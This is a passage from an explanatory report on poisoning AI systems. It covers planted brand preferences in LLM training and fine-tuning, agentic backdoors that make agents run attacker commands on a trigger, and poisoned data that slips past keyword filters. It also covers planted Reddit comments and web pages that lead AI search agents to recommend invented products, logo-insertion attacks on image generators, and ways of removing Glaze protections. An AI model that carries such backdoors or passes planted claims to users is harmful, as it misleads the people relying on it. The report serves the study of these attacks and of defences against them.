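The same 2024 paper tested whether planted product preferences survived from pretraining to a finished chatbot. The team trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. The planted text was sample conversations in which a user compared two products and the assistant always preferred the same one, such as HP printers over Epson printers. The team used 50 product pairs and 50 pairs of false factual claims, and the poisoning did not rely on a trigger. They wrote 50 questions for each pair and held out ten of the 50 for testing.

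After two stages of fine-tuning, the poisoned models still favoured the chosen products more than clean models did. The paper warns that companies have a financial interest in making chatbots recommend their products in this way.

But 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens. If the team planted all 100 pairs in the same models and gave them equal space, each pair had about a million tokens, or 20,000 comments of 50 tokens each. The team tried smaller shares only with the gibberish backdoor, which still survived fine-tuning when its share was 0.001 percent. The tests therefore didn't show whether a product preference would survive at a share a seller could plausibly reach.

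In 2026, Graf and colleagues tested whether planted promotion survives fine-tuning. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text containing planted praise for one company over another: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, or Pfizer and Moderna. The planted text made up 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 percent of the tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. To measure its preference, they compared pairs of answers that were identical except for swapped company names, and recorded how often the model gave a higher probability to the version favouring the promoted company. A model with no preference would score 50 percent.

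Before fine-tuning, the clean model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 52.5 percent. The lowest share of planted text raised this by 11.2 points and the highest by 19 points. After fine-tuning, the gains were 2.3 and 2.6 points. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect from larger models. At the highest share, it removed about 60 percent of the gain in the smallest model but more than 85 percent in the two largest.

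Some of the remaining effect may be chance. In the largest model, a 0.01 percent share of planted text left a gain of 3.3 points after fine-tuning, compared with 2.6 points for ten times as much text. Most of the tests used planted text with labels such as "User" and "Assistant", which a filter could easily recognise. When the team removed the labels to make the text look more like an ordinary comment, the largest fine-tuned model was 0.3 points less favourable to the promoted company than the clean model.

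The two teams' results are hard to reconcile. One found product preferences that lasted through two stages of fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the other found that one stage nearly erased such preferences at 1.3 billion parameters. The teams fine-tuned on different data, which may explain the difference. If so, a seller's success depends on a developer's choice of fine-tuning data, which the seller can neither see nor predict.

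It is also unclear how much a two-point gain matters in practice. The test gave the model two named companies, whereas a shopper usually asks for a good car without naming any. Parikh's results showed that the brand a model names most readily is often not the one it recommends.

The planted text was also unusually repetitive. Graf and colleagues drew it all from 40 short questions and answers per pair of companies, so filling 0.1 percent of the largest model's data meant repeating each one roughly 26,000 times. A developer that looked for repeated passages would have a good chance of noticing. On the other hand, all three pairs were famous companies. Neither team tested an obscure brand, which would face much less competing text.

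### Amount or share

The cost of planting a preference varies greatly with whether the effect depends on the amount of planted text or its share of the data. Graf and colleagues report their results by share, but they trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the amounts can be calculated. The table lists some of their results by number of planted tokens.

| Planted tokens | Model size (parameters) | Share of data | Gain before fine-tuning (points) | Gain after fine-tuning (points) |
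|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |
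| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the amount of planted text predicts the gain well. About 260,000 planted tokens in the smallest model and 284,000 in the 709-million-parameter model gave gains of 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the planted share of the training data differed tenfold. The gain levels off near 20 points once the planted text passes a few million tokens. The rows for 520,000 and 600,000 tokens fit less well, because the model with the higher share gained nearly 5 points more.

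This comparison is inconclusive because the models differ in size as well as in the poisoned share of their training data. A larger model may learn more from each example, which could hide the effect of a smaller poisoned share. Souly and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed. The number of poisoned examples still mattered most, even when they planted a backdoor during fine-tuning and increased the clean data a hundredfold. But all their tests used triggers, and none involved a preference for a brand.

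After fine-tuning, the amount of planted text no longer predicts the gain well. In the largest model, 52 million planted tokens left almost the same gain as 520,000, so a seller that paid for a hundred times as much text would have got almost no extra benefit.

Suppose a seller wants a model trained on a trillion tokens to show the same effect that a 0.001 percent share had in the 709-million model. If the effect depends on the number of planted tokens, the seller needs 284,000 tokens, or about 5,700 surviving comments of 50 tokens each. With an inclusion probability of 0.13 percent, it would have to try to place comments on about 4 million crawled pages. If the effect depends on the planted tokens' share of the training data, the seller needs the 200,000 surviving comments calculated earlier and would have to try about 150 million pages. These are rough calculations from the published figures,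 not estimates by Graf and colleagues.

Most of those pages have no comment section, so the seller would post only about 144,000 comments in the first case. At 17 cents each, they would cost about $24,000, before accounting for any that moderators remove, compared with $840,000 in the second case. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, the cost in the first case would stay the same, while the cost in the second would rise to $8.4 million.

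Even the lower figure is far too high for the desk maker in the earlier example, which stood to earn $40,000 if a chatbot came to favour its desks. Moving a model from even odds to certainty is a gain of 50 points, so if earnings rise in proportion, a gain of 2 points is worth $1,600, or $1,440 after the discount for delay. For a 2-point gain to recover $24,000, the full 50-point gain would have to be worth about $670,000 to the brand, and more if moderators removed some of the comments or the brand risked a penalty. Some large companies have that much at stake, but they can also buy a great deal of advertising for $24,000.

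Somebody who wants to make a model worse in general probably has to think in terms of share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with a controlled share of random poison and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where Δ is the relative increase in the model's prediction error (measured as perplexity), ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Both depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. If this pattern holds for commercial models, a group such as Poison Fountain would have to supply more and more corrupted text as training sets grow, just to do the same damage. Halder and colleagues did not test planted preferences.

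### A planted behaviour that grew stronger with size

Other content planted in pretraining may survive fine-tuning, despite the weak results for brands. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer). It was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker when a trigger appeared. The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned the models in three stages on clean data.

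One version used a trigger that could turn up in ordinary work. With the more effective form of planted text, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 tries on 13 percent of test requests in the smallest finished model, 52 percent in the middle one and 93 percent in the largest. The later stages of fine-tuning barely weakened it. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for brands, where the larger models lost more of the effect.

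The difference may come from what the models learned in fine-tuning. The agents' clean training examples contained nothing about the trigger, so nothing replaced the planted association. Fine-tuning for chat may encourage balanced answers to questions that compare two companies, which would directly counteract a planted preference. Neither team tested this explanation.

Planted documents that stated the association as a fact usually had a far stronger effect on the finished model than sample conversations that demonstrated it. The planted praise for Citroen and the other companies took the form of questions and answers. Promotional articles like those GEO firms publish consist mostly of plain statements, so their effect might last longer than those tests suggest. However, Hu and colleagues did not try the method on product preferences, and they note that nobody knows whether behaviour that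 can't be reduced to a memorised string would last as well.

Their results also show that 250 documents is a poor guide to what an advertiser would need. With a rare trigger and a much smaller share of planted text, the success rate fell from 20 percent of requests to about 1 percent. At the lowest share, 2,500 documents produced the behaviour on just 1.4 percent of requests, although Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many to produce gibberish. Counting the method as successful if it works once in 32 tries also overstates its value to a seller, because most shoppers ask a question only once.

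### Promotion planted during fine-tuning

Planted promotion works much better when it enters at the fine-tuning stage, which uses far less data and has more influence on how the model answers. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of planted bias, including advertisements for an invented shop. In one example, a model asked to summarise a complaint about a broken glass product ended by recommending the shop, without needing a trigger.

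In one experiment, planting 25 examples among about 10,000 was enough to make a model give biased answers 69.4 percent of the time on the targeted task. The researchers then used distillation, a common way to make cheaper models, to train a smaller model on the first one's answers. The smaller model gave biased answers 76.9 percent of the time. When the researchers tried to spread a bias across many tasks, the smaller model showed it roughly 6 to 29 times as often as the original on tasks absent from its training. A company that planted a preference in one widely copied model might therefore reach the users of several others.

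All this requires access that a website owner doesn't have. Chaudhari and colleagues imagine an attacker paying some of the contractors who write fine-tuning examples. Twenty-five examples are perhaps a day's work, so the bribe would be most of the cost. The team found that filters for odd text, bias detectors and AI graders did not reliably catch the planted examples, and a contractor could defend a slightly promotional answer as a style choice.

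Two newer papers suggest that searching fine-tuning data for brand names would not be enough to catch planted promotion. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), poisoned training examples about organic chemistry taught a model to mention the company NordVPN in its answers. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) builds on research into subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preferences from text that doesn't openly express them. The researchers had a model write short answers while secretly favouring a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that matched a list of about 100 keyword patterns or that an AI judge considered favourable to the subject. The remaining answers looked like ordinary training data for concise writing, but training on them still passed on the preference.

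These methods would lower a dishonest data supplier's risk of discovery. They would also make the planted promotion harder to sell, because an advertiser inspecting the training data could not tell that it contained any.

### Logos in generated images

A simple form of covert product placement is to make an image generator add a logo to pictures when users haven't asked for one. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Silent Branding Attack* by editing logos into existing pictures, for example onto a bag or a piece of furniture, and leaving the captions unchanged. A generator trained on enough of these pictures learns to add the logo without any trigger in the user's request.

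The team fine-tuned SDXL, a popular open image generator, on 3,000 pictures. It used invented logos in this test so that the generator would not already know them. When a quarter of the training pictures contained the logo, it appeared in 10.5 percent of the generator's output. That rose to 25.6 percent when half the pictures contained it and to 45 percent when all of them did. The number of altered pictures can be very small. In a set of 78 tarot cards used to teach a generator an artistic style, altering a quarter of the cards put the logo in about 14 percent of new pictures.

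Output quality hardly changed, and people who checked the training pictures one at a time rarely noticed the edits. GPT-4o did little better on single pictures, but it often detected the repeated logo when given several together. Screening pictures in groups therefore looks like a promising defence, though the team found it expensive to run.

Tying the logo to a particular product took far fewer altered pictures. When the team put the logo only on backpacks, altering 5 percent of the pictures was enough to make it appear in nearly half the test images. This version would also suit a manufacturer better, since a backpack company gains little from having its logo on unrelated items such as tarot cards.

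These results apply to an advertiser who prepares a whole dataset, uploads it to a sharing site, and persuades people to train on it. The advertiser controls every picture in the set but reaches only the people who choose it and anyone who sees or trains on their models' output. Jang and colleagues found that a second generator trained on the first one's pictures also reproduced the logo.

Reaching the base model that everybody uses would be much harder. If it took a quarter of the training pictures, a buyer would need 150 million of the 600 million in LAION-Aesthetic. The expired domains that Carlini and colleagues priced at $60 a year would have given a buyer about 0.01 percent of a similar dataset, or 1/2,500 of that share. Jang and colleagues did not test pretraining, so the share needed could be quite different.

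A brand may be easier to promote if the generator has already learned it. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) describes fine-tuning a generator on 125 pictures of Pepsi so that requests for "cola" would produce that brand. A clearly recognisable Pepsi logo appeared in 3.4 percent of the output after four passes through the pictures and in 54.8 percent after ten. The word "cola" served as the trigger and is a word that ordinary users type.

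The most famous brands already get this kind of placement without poisoning anything. *CIDER* (2025) found that leading image generators often add brands to pictures when the request names none, such as an Apple logo on a laptop. The generators presumably learned this from the many photographs of laptops with that logo. Apple therefore has little reason to pay for more placement, and a rival laptop maker's planted images would have to outweigh those photographs.

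Advertisers may find it easier to bypass training data altogether. Users of open image generators share small add-on files, known as LoRAs, that teach a generator a new style or subject. *Customization under Fire* (2026) considers an attacker who tampers with a popular add-on so that requests about a broad subject such as sport produce pictures with a company's logo. If anyone complained, the attacker could call the logo a random error. An advertiser could test such a file before releasing it, would not have to get it past a crawler or a filter, and could judge its reach by the number of downloads.

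## Whether planted pages and comments work without training

When a seller plants a page for chatbots to look up, the search system has to retrieve it and the model has to use it in the answer. The page doesn't have to get past training filters, and its effect doesn't have to survive fine-tuning. Researchers have tested both retrieval and use, and most failures seem to happen at retrieval.

### How a page's wording affects AI answers

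Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term "generative engine optimisation" in *GEO*. They collected 10,000 questions with the top five Google results for each, and used 1,000 of them for testing. GPT-3.5 answered each question from its five pages. The researchers then rewrote one page in one of nine ways and had the model answer again. They measured a page's visibility by the number of words in sentences citing it, giving less weight to sentences further down the answer.

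An unaltered page scored 19.3. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, a gain of 41 percent, while adding statistics raised it to 25.2 and adding references to 24.6. Filling the page with words from the question, an old search-engine trick, lowered it to 17.7. On Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1. When all five pages added references, the page that Google ranked fifth more than doubled its visibility, and the visibility of the top-ranked page fell by 30 percent.

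These tests started with pages that the search engine had already found. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tried similar rewrites on more than 1,900 queries about subjects including shop products, video games and news, and checked whether the model cited the rewritten page earlier. Most rewrites had very little effect. Moving a page up the list of search results given to the model had a much larger effect.

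The newest test found a stronger effect from wording, but under unusual conditions. For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026), Kong, Wang and colleagues built a public website with 80 invented brands. Each brand had six products with the same specifications and almost the same price, and only the descriptions and reviews differed. The team gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the addresses of the six pages and asked them to rank the products. One method, which repeatedly rewrites text according to how models rank it, put its product first for 66 to 76 percent of the brands, compared with the 17 percent expected by chance.

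The team had tuned the winning text partly on ChatGPT's own rankings, and it did not work on every model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the descriptions as plain text, ranked that version last on average. Reversing the order of the links raised the method's success rate in ChatGPT from 74 to 94 percent. Wording can evidently decide between otherwise identical products, but sellers rarely compete on such equal terms. The models also did not have to find the descriptions themselves, because the team supplied them.

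Kong and colleagues also had a model rewrite 80 product descriptions following the advice to add statistics. In every rewrite, an automatic check flagged numbers that contradicted the product's specifications or had no basis in them. A seller who automates this advice could easily publish false claims.

### Thirteen words on a Reddit thread

The most detailed test of planted comments is *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, by a team at Cornell Tech. A deep-research agent is an AI system that breaks a question into many web searches, reads the results and writes a report with sources. The team tested three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions in 11 groups. Each group contained many wordings of much the same request.

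User-generated content made up 17 to 23 percent of the pages that the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 groups of questions, each agent retrieved at least one user-generated page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. A seller who planted one comment on a recurring page could therefore reach many people without predicting how they would word their questions.

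The team used software to alter the agents' search results, and posted nothing online. Whenever a chosen page appeared in the results, the software added about 13 words of praise for an invented product or business to the search engine's short extract from that page. The praise was worded as an ordinary recommendation, with no hidden instructions to the model.

For questions about Mexican food near Austin, the team invented a restaurant, Sol Azteca, and added a sentence about it to the extract from a Reddit thread. Before the change, Co-STORM recommended real restaurants such as Matt's El Rancho and Suerte. Afterwards, its report still began with Matt's El Rancho, but it also called Sol Azteca "highly recommended for those looking for authentic Mexican cuisine" and cited the Reddit thread.

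The table gives the results across all topics when the team altered one page per topic.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports naming the invented entity, when retrieved | Reports naming it, over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The third column is a conditional rate, because it counts only the runs in which the agent found the altered page. The last column counts every run, and it equals the other two multiplied together:

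P(named) = P(retrieved) × P(named, if retrieved)

For Co-STORM, the overall rate is 0.606 × 0.506, or about 0.307. The conditional rates of 38 to 51 percent measure how often the thread sways a model that has retrieved it. A restaurant owner would care more about the overall rates of 22 to 37 percent, because some customers' agents never find the thread.

Altering three pages per topic raised the overall rates to between 33 and 46 percent, mostly because the agents were more likely to retrieve at least one. The rates also varied by subject. When Co-STORM retrieved the altered page, it named an invented brunch restaurant 89 percent of the time but an invented cryptocurrency only 30 percent of the time. For weight-loss supplements, none of the agents retrieved the altered page.

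A commenter can't choose which words a search engine will show in its extract, so the team also tested the agents on whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text was at most 4 percent of what the agents retrieved. With three altered pages per topic, the overall rates were 18 to 31 percent, so the method still worked when the model had to pick the recommendation out of a long discussion.

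### The supplement test and its limits

After the team released a draft, moderators of a supplement forum changed how they handled this kind of spam. Wikipedia editors had also noticed a flood of promotional content, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*.

The team then adapted 460 questions from Reddit posts about supplements and similar substances, choosing questions on which there was little good evidence. It ran these through Co-STORM and planted extracts promoting a compound that doesn't exist. The agent retrieved the planted text for 99 questions and named the compound in 46 reports, 10 percent of the total. One report included the claim that some people had switched to the compound for better energy and recovery.

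When Co-STORM found the planted text, it named the compound 46 percent of the time, close to its 51 percent in the main test. The overall rate was lower because these questions were more varied, so any single page came up less often. A seller in a market with such varied questions would need to comment on more pages.

The results probably overstate what a real commenter could achieve. The team did not test how many planted comments moderators would delete. It chose its target pages from the agents' own search records, whereas a commenter would have to guess them from ordinary searches. All three agents also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model now well behind the best, and newer models may be harder to fool.

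The team did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant posting false claims on the live web, but it did examine what they cite. User-generated content made up 12.1 percent of the citations in reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of 748 citations in reports by OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI's product would therefore be much less likely to cite a planted comment, although an agent may read pages that it doesn't cite.

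### Three defences and their costs

The Cornell Tech team tried three ways to protect the agents. The simplest was to block eight sites that publish user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, so that no comment on those sites could reach the agents. Blocking them reduced the average number of pages that Co-STORM retrieved per question from 12.5 to 10.2, and the reports' score from an AI grader fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

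That looks like a small loss, but the grader may not detect what is missing. Someone asking how to cancel a broadband contract may learn more from angry customers than from the company's help page. The block list also misses smaller forums that accept public comments.

Another option is to screen the text before the agent uses it. Having a model judge every piece of user-generated text would add 7 to 11 percent to the number of model calls, and judging every retrieved page would add 33 to 61 percent. The team did not measure how many planted comments such a judge would catch. It tested three detectors that need less computation and look for unnatural language. They scored between 0.62 and 0.68, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The planted text read more smoothly than real comments, so a filter that removed awkward writing would mostly delete honest people's comments.

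The team also looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports. It compared each manipulated report with a clean one on the same question. These pairs were more alike than clean reports on differently worded questions from the same group, since one added restaurant hardly changes a report. The comparison is a little unfair to the defence, because reports on the same question should be more alike anyway, but it suggests that looking for unusual reports won't catch a single planted name.

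Of the three, only blocking clearly works, and its measured downside is small. A developer could block selectively, for example by ignoring forums when recommending supplements but keeping them for questions about cancelling a contract. The team did not test selective blocking.

### The invented concept and the invented keyboard

Tests on the live web show where planted pages fail. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese ones. The team, mostly from Fudan University in Shanghai, first recorded which sites each service cited, then posted articles on nine of the most-cited sites that let new accounts publish, such as Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu.

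The articles covered an invented engineering concept called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented ergonomic keyboard, and the real question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each contained made-up names and numbers that the team could recognise in an answer. The rates in the table cover the period from the day a service first cited the articles, and they exclude services that never did.

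| Topic | Services that cited it within seven days | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

Over the whole week, 17.5 percent of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5 percent repeated a planted detail, counting answers from services that never cited the articles. A citation often had no visible effect on the answer. Perplexity linked to articles about the invented concept in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a planted detail. None of the four English-language services cited the keyboard articles that week, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*.

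The most likely explanation is competition from other pages. Nobody else had written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, so a service that searched for it had little else to use, whereas thousands of people have written about AI and programming jobs. The keyboard was invented too, but some questions about it asked for comparisons or buying advice, and the web has many reviews of real keyboards. Liu and colleagues caution that the topics, the amount of competition and the kinds of question all changed together, so their test can't show which of these caused the different results.

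Their follow-up test suggests that planted articles can work even when the product is invented. They made up ten more subjects and posted one article about each on three sites. Within a week, services had cited an article or repeated a planted detail for nine of the ten. They cited the articles in 51 percent of answers about an invented snack shop, 23 percent about a toy and 22 percent about a smart-home device. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the services seem to have misread.

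Chatbots often fail to use a planted page even when it has little or no competition. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) chose 56 subjects on which the web had little or nothing, published one page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Of the 504 answers, 31 percent drew on the planted page or at least listed it as a source.

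The site that hosted the page made the biggest difference. Pages on a domain more than six years old succeeded 56 percent of the time. Pages on new sites succeeded 29 percent of the time if the team had submitted them to Google, and never if it hadn't. Features that GEO guides recommend, such as statistics, references and an early summary, had no detectable effect. The team could rule out a doubling or halving of the odds of success, but not a smaller effect.

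Liu and colleagues also found that the choice of site mattered. They wrote pairs of matching articles about little-known travel destinations and put one of each pair on a site that AI services often cited. That article always appeared in answers first. On the best of the rarely cited sites, it took 20 articles to get any result. The team also put 40 articles on its own WordPress site, and none were cited within a week.

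Caution gives users only limited protection. When Guerra and colleagues worded their questions sceptically, the planted pages succeeded only slightly less often, and the difference could have been due to chance. Of all the answers that used or cited a planted page, 73 percent contained no warning that the information was doubtful.

Every question in that study included the planted term or claim. Success on such questions is useful to a seller who has already made people curious about a new supplement, but much less useful to a keyboard maker whose customers simply ask for a good keyboard. Most planted pages probably fail to influence answers to questions like the keyboard one, although two chatbots did list the invented Apollo-9 wristband after 11 planted articles.

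### Comparison with poisoning training data

Even so, planted pages have large practical advantages over poisoned training data. Liu and colleagues paid a Chinese vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor put 13 posts on five public sites within 28 minutes, and within another hour ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had cited one of them and repeated its invented details. This was a single purchase on a subject with no competition, so it doesn't show how often such promotion works in general.

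| | Planted pages | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $14 for 13 posts in one test | Roughly $24,000 to $840,000 for a shift of about 2 points, before moderation |
| Speed | About an hour to a week | At least three to five months |
| Measuring the result | Ask the question and check the sources | Outsiders can't separate the effect from other causes |
| Durability | While search systems keep finding the page | Until the developer retires the model |
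| Exposure | The answer often links to the page | No link, but far more text to post |

The poisoning costs in the table come from the earlier estimates for a model trained on a trillion tokens. The two costs are not directly comparable, because a citation is worth less than a lasting preference.

Measuring the result is cheap too. Most of the 13 GEO providers that Liu and colleagues surveyed offer to monitor AI answers, and prices at the English-language firms start at $29 a month.

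The main advantage of poisoning training data is that the effect lasts, but planted claims can also outlast the pages they appeared on. After Liu and colleagues deleted their articles on day 11, Doubao kept citing those about the invented concept for the remaining four days of the test.

Some claims last much longer. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* describes how, in 2024, a Swedish team uploaded two fake studies of an invented skin condition called bixonimania. Within weeks, chatbots were describing it as real. In 2026 ChatGPT described it as probably made up, then a few days later as real. By then other researchers had cited the fake studies in published papers, so the claim no longer depended on the original pages. ChatGPT could have found the claim in one of those papers or learned it in training, and nobody has shown which.

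Planted pages are easier to trace than poisoned training data, because a rival or moderator can follow a citation to the post. The vendor's accounts in the $14 purchase had previously posted about unrelated businesses, which would look suspicious to anyone who checked. Poisoned training data leaves no citation to follow, but it can require thousands of public comments, which moderators might notice.

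If the desk maker from the earlier example renewed a $14 package every month for a year, it would pay $168. With the same $600 expected penalty, its total cost would be $768. It would then need a 1.9 percent chance of earning the $40,000 to break even, compared with about 4.4 percent for poisoning training data. Desks are a crowded subject, so the firm might not have even a 1.9 percent chance, but it would find out within weeks and could stop paying. The expected penalty would now be nearly four fifths of its cost, so a greater risk of punishment would deter it far more than a higher price for posts.

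Planting pages therefore leaves most sellers with little reason to pay for training-data poisoning, although the same posts may still reach a later model's training data at no extra cost. Sellers would have more reason to target training if AI services stopped citing sites that accept public posts, or if models answered more shopping questions without searching the web.

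## Whether protective changes to images and music hold up

Artists who object to training can't use retrieval as sellers can, so they depend on altering their pictures. An alteration has to change what a model learns and survive any processing a developer or imitator applies to the picture before training. The researchers who built Glaze and Nightshade reported that their tools met both requirements. Other teams have since removed the alterations from protected pictures, sometimes with software older than the tools.

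### How the changes work

Part of an image generator, called the feature extractor, turns each picture into a list of numbers that describes its shapes, colours and brushwork. The generator learns to match these numbers, rather than the pixels themselves, with words. Two pictures that look the same to a person usually get similar numbers, but software can search for the exceptions. It repeatedly makes small changes to a picture that move its numbers towards a chosen target, while limiting how visible the changes are.

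Glaze and Nightshade both solve a problem of this form:

choose δ to minimise D(F(x + δ), F(y)), keeping the size of δ below p

where x is the artist's picture, δ is the set of changes to its pixels and F is the feature extractor, so F(x + δ) is the model's description of the altered picture. The target is a second picture, y. D measures the distance between the two descriptions, and p is the limit on how visible the changes may be.

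The tools differ mainly in the target. Glaze picks an art style fairly distant from the artist's own, has an AI model repaint the picture in that style and uses the result as the target y. Both versions show the same scene, so the changes mostly affect style. A model fine-tuned on many cloaked pictures then associates the artist's name with a blend of the real style and the chosen one.

To poison the concept "dog", Nightshade alters a captioned photograph of a dog so that a model's internal description of it moves towards that of a typical generated picture of something unrelated, such as a cat. A person still sees a correctly captioned dog, but a model trained on enough of these photographs starts to draw cats when a user asks for a dog.

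### The original Glaze tests

Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, tested the style cloak on pictures by four working artists and 195 historical painters. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, then its newest version, on each artist's pictures with and without cloaks. Other artists then judged whether the protection had succeeded, using imitations of 13 of the 199 artists. They judged that it had in 93 to 94 percent of cases with cloaks, compared with 4 to 5 percent without.

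The cloaks also succeeded about 92 percent of the time on Scenario, a commercial service that learns a style from uploaded pictures. When only a quarter of an artist's pictures had cloaks, the rate was 87 percent. The team tried to defeat its own tool by adding noise to the pictures, compressing them, cleaning up the results and training a more resistant model, but the rate never fell below 85 percent. These figures count a badly made imitation as a success for the cloak, even if some of the style comes through.

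Artists seemed willing to accept the visible effects. Of 1,156 surveyed, more than 92 percent said they would post pictures cloaked at the strength used in the tests. Nearly a third said they would accept a much stronger setting, which made changes anyone could see.

### The original Nightshade tests

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on four image generators. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures and updated three existing models, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new pictures. They targeted 121 concepts, all of them common objects or art styles.

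The team first tried a cruder method, pairing pictures of cats with captions about dogs. About 1,000 of these pictures spoiled more than 90 percent of requests for the targeted concept, but an ordinary check of whether captions match pictures caught 89 percent of them. Nightshade spoiled 70 to 80 percent of requests with 50 pictures and more than 84 percent with 200. It needs fewer because its pictures all pull the model towards the same typical cat, while ordinary pictures of dogs vary too much to pull it in one direction. Pictures treated with Glaze, which is designed to disguise an artist's style, did little better than the miscaptioned ones at poisoning a concept.

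The damage also spread to related words. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion XL failed to draw the requested concept, according to how far that concept was from the poisoned one in the model's own measure of meaning.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Failures with 100 poisoned pictures | Failures with 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
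| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

Clean models failed up to 8 percent of the time, so the last row shows no effect. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled requests for "puppy" and "husky", and poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled those naming the fantasy painter Michael Whelan. A developer therefore couldn't repair the model by replacing one word in users' requests.

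When the team poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, Stable Diffusion XL scored worse overall than a generator from 2017, even on requests unrelated to those concepts. But that took 25,000 poisoned pictures, which would be a fifth of the new data if the update again contained 100,000 clean pictures.

The low numbers for single concepts also depend on small updates. If about 0.1 percent of the new pictures show dogs, as in LAION-Aesthetic, an update of 100,000 contains about 100 pictures of dogs, and 100 poisoned pictures would equal them in number. In the model trained from scratch, poisoning a concept required about 2 percent as many poisoned pictures as clean ones related to it, and the number needed rose in proportion to the clean pictures. The existing models had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pictures. At 2 percent, poisoning one concept in a new model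 trained on the same data would take about 20,000 pictures. That is far fewer than the 6 million suggested by the formula for classifiers, but artists would need to agree on the concept and get all 20,000 into the training data.

### Removing a style cloak

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, against an imitator who tries to get round them. They protected 18 pictures by each of five historical and five contemporary artists, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures. Paid online workers compared each imitation with one from a model trained on unprotected pictures. The workers would prefer the imitation from protected pictures about 50 percent of the time if protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

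Glaze did worse than expected even before anyone tried to remove it. The workers preferred the imitation from cloaked pictures 30 percent of the time, whereas Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original tests implied at most 10 percent. Artists can't control which program an imitator uses, and Glaze probably did worse here because Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned with a widely used public program instead of the Glaze team's own.

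The team then tried four ways of cleaning the pictures before training. The most effective added random noise and then used an AI enlargement tool to redraw the fine detail, which replaced much of the cloak. The median artist's score rose above 40 percent for all three tools. Fame made little difference, with averages of 42.2 percent for historical artists and 43.5 percent for contemporary ones. The Glaze team had criticised an earlier removal method for working mainly on famous painters whose styles the generator had already learned.

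The judges were members of the public because most of the artists the team approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Artists might have noticed more faults, but an illustrator loses a commission when a customer finds the imitation good enough, so the public's judgement may be a better measure of lost income.

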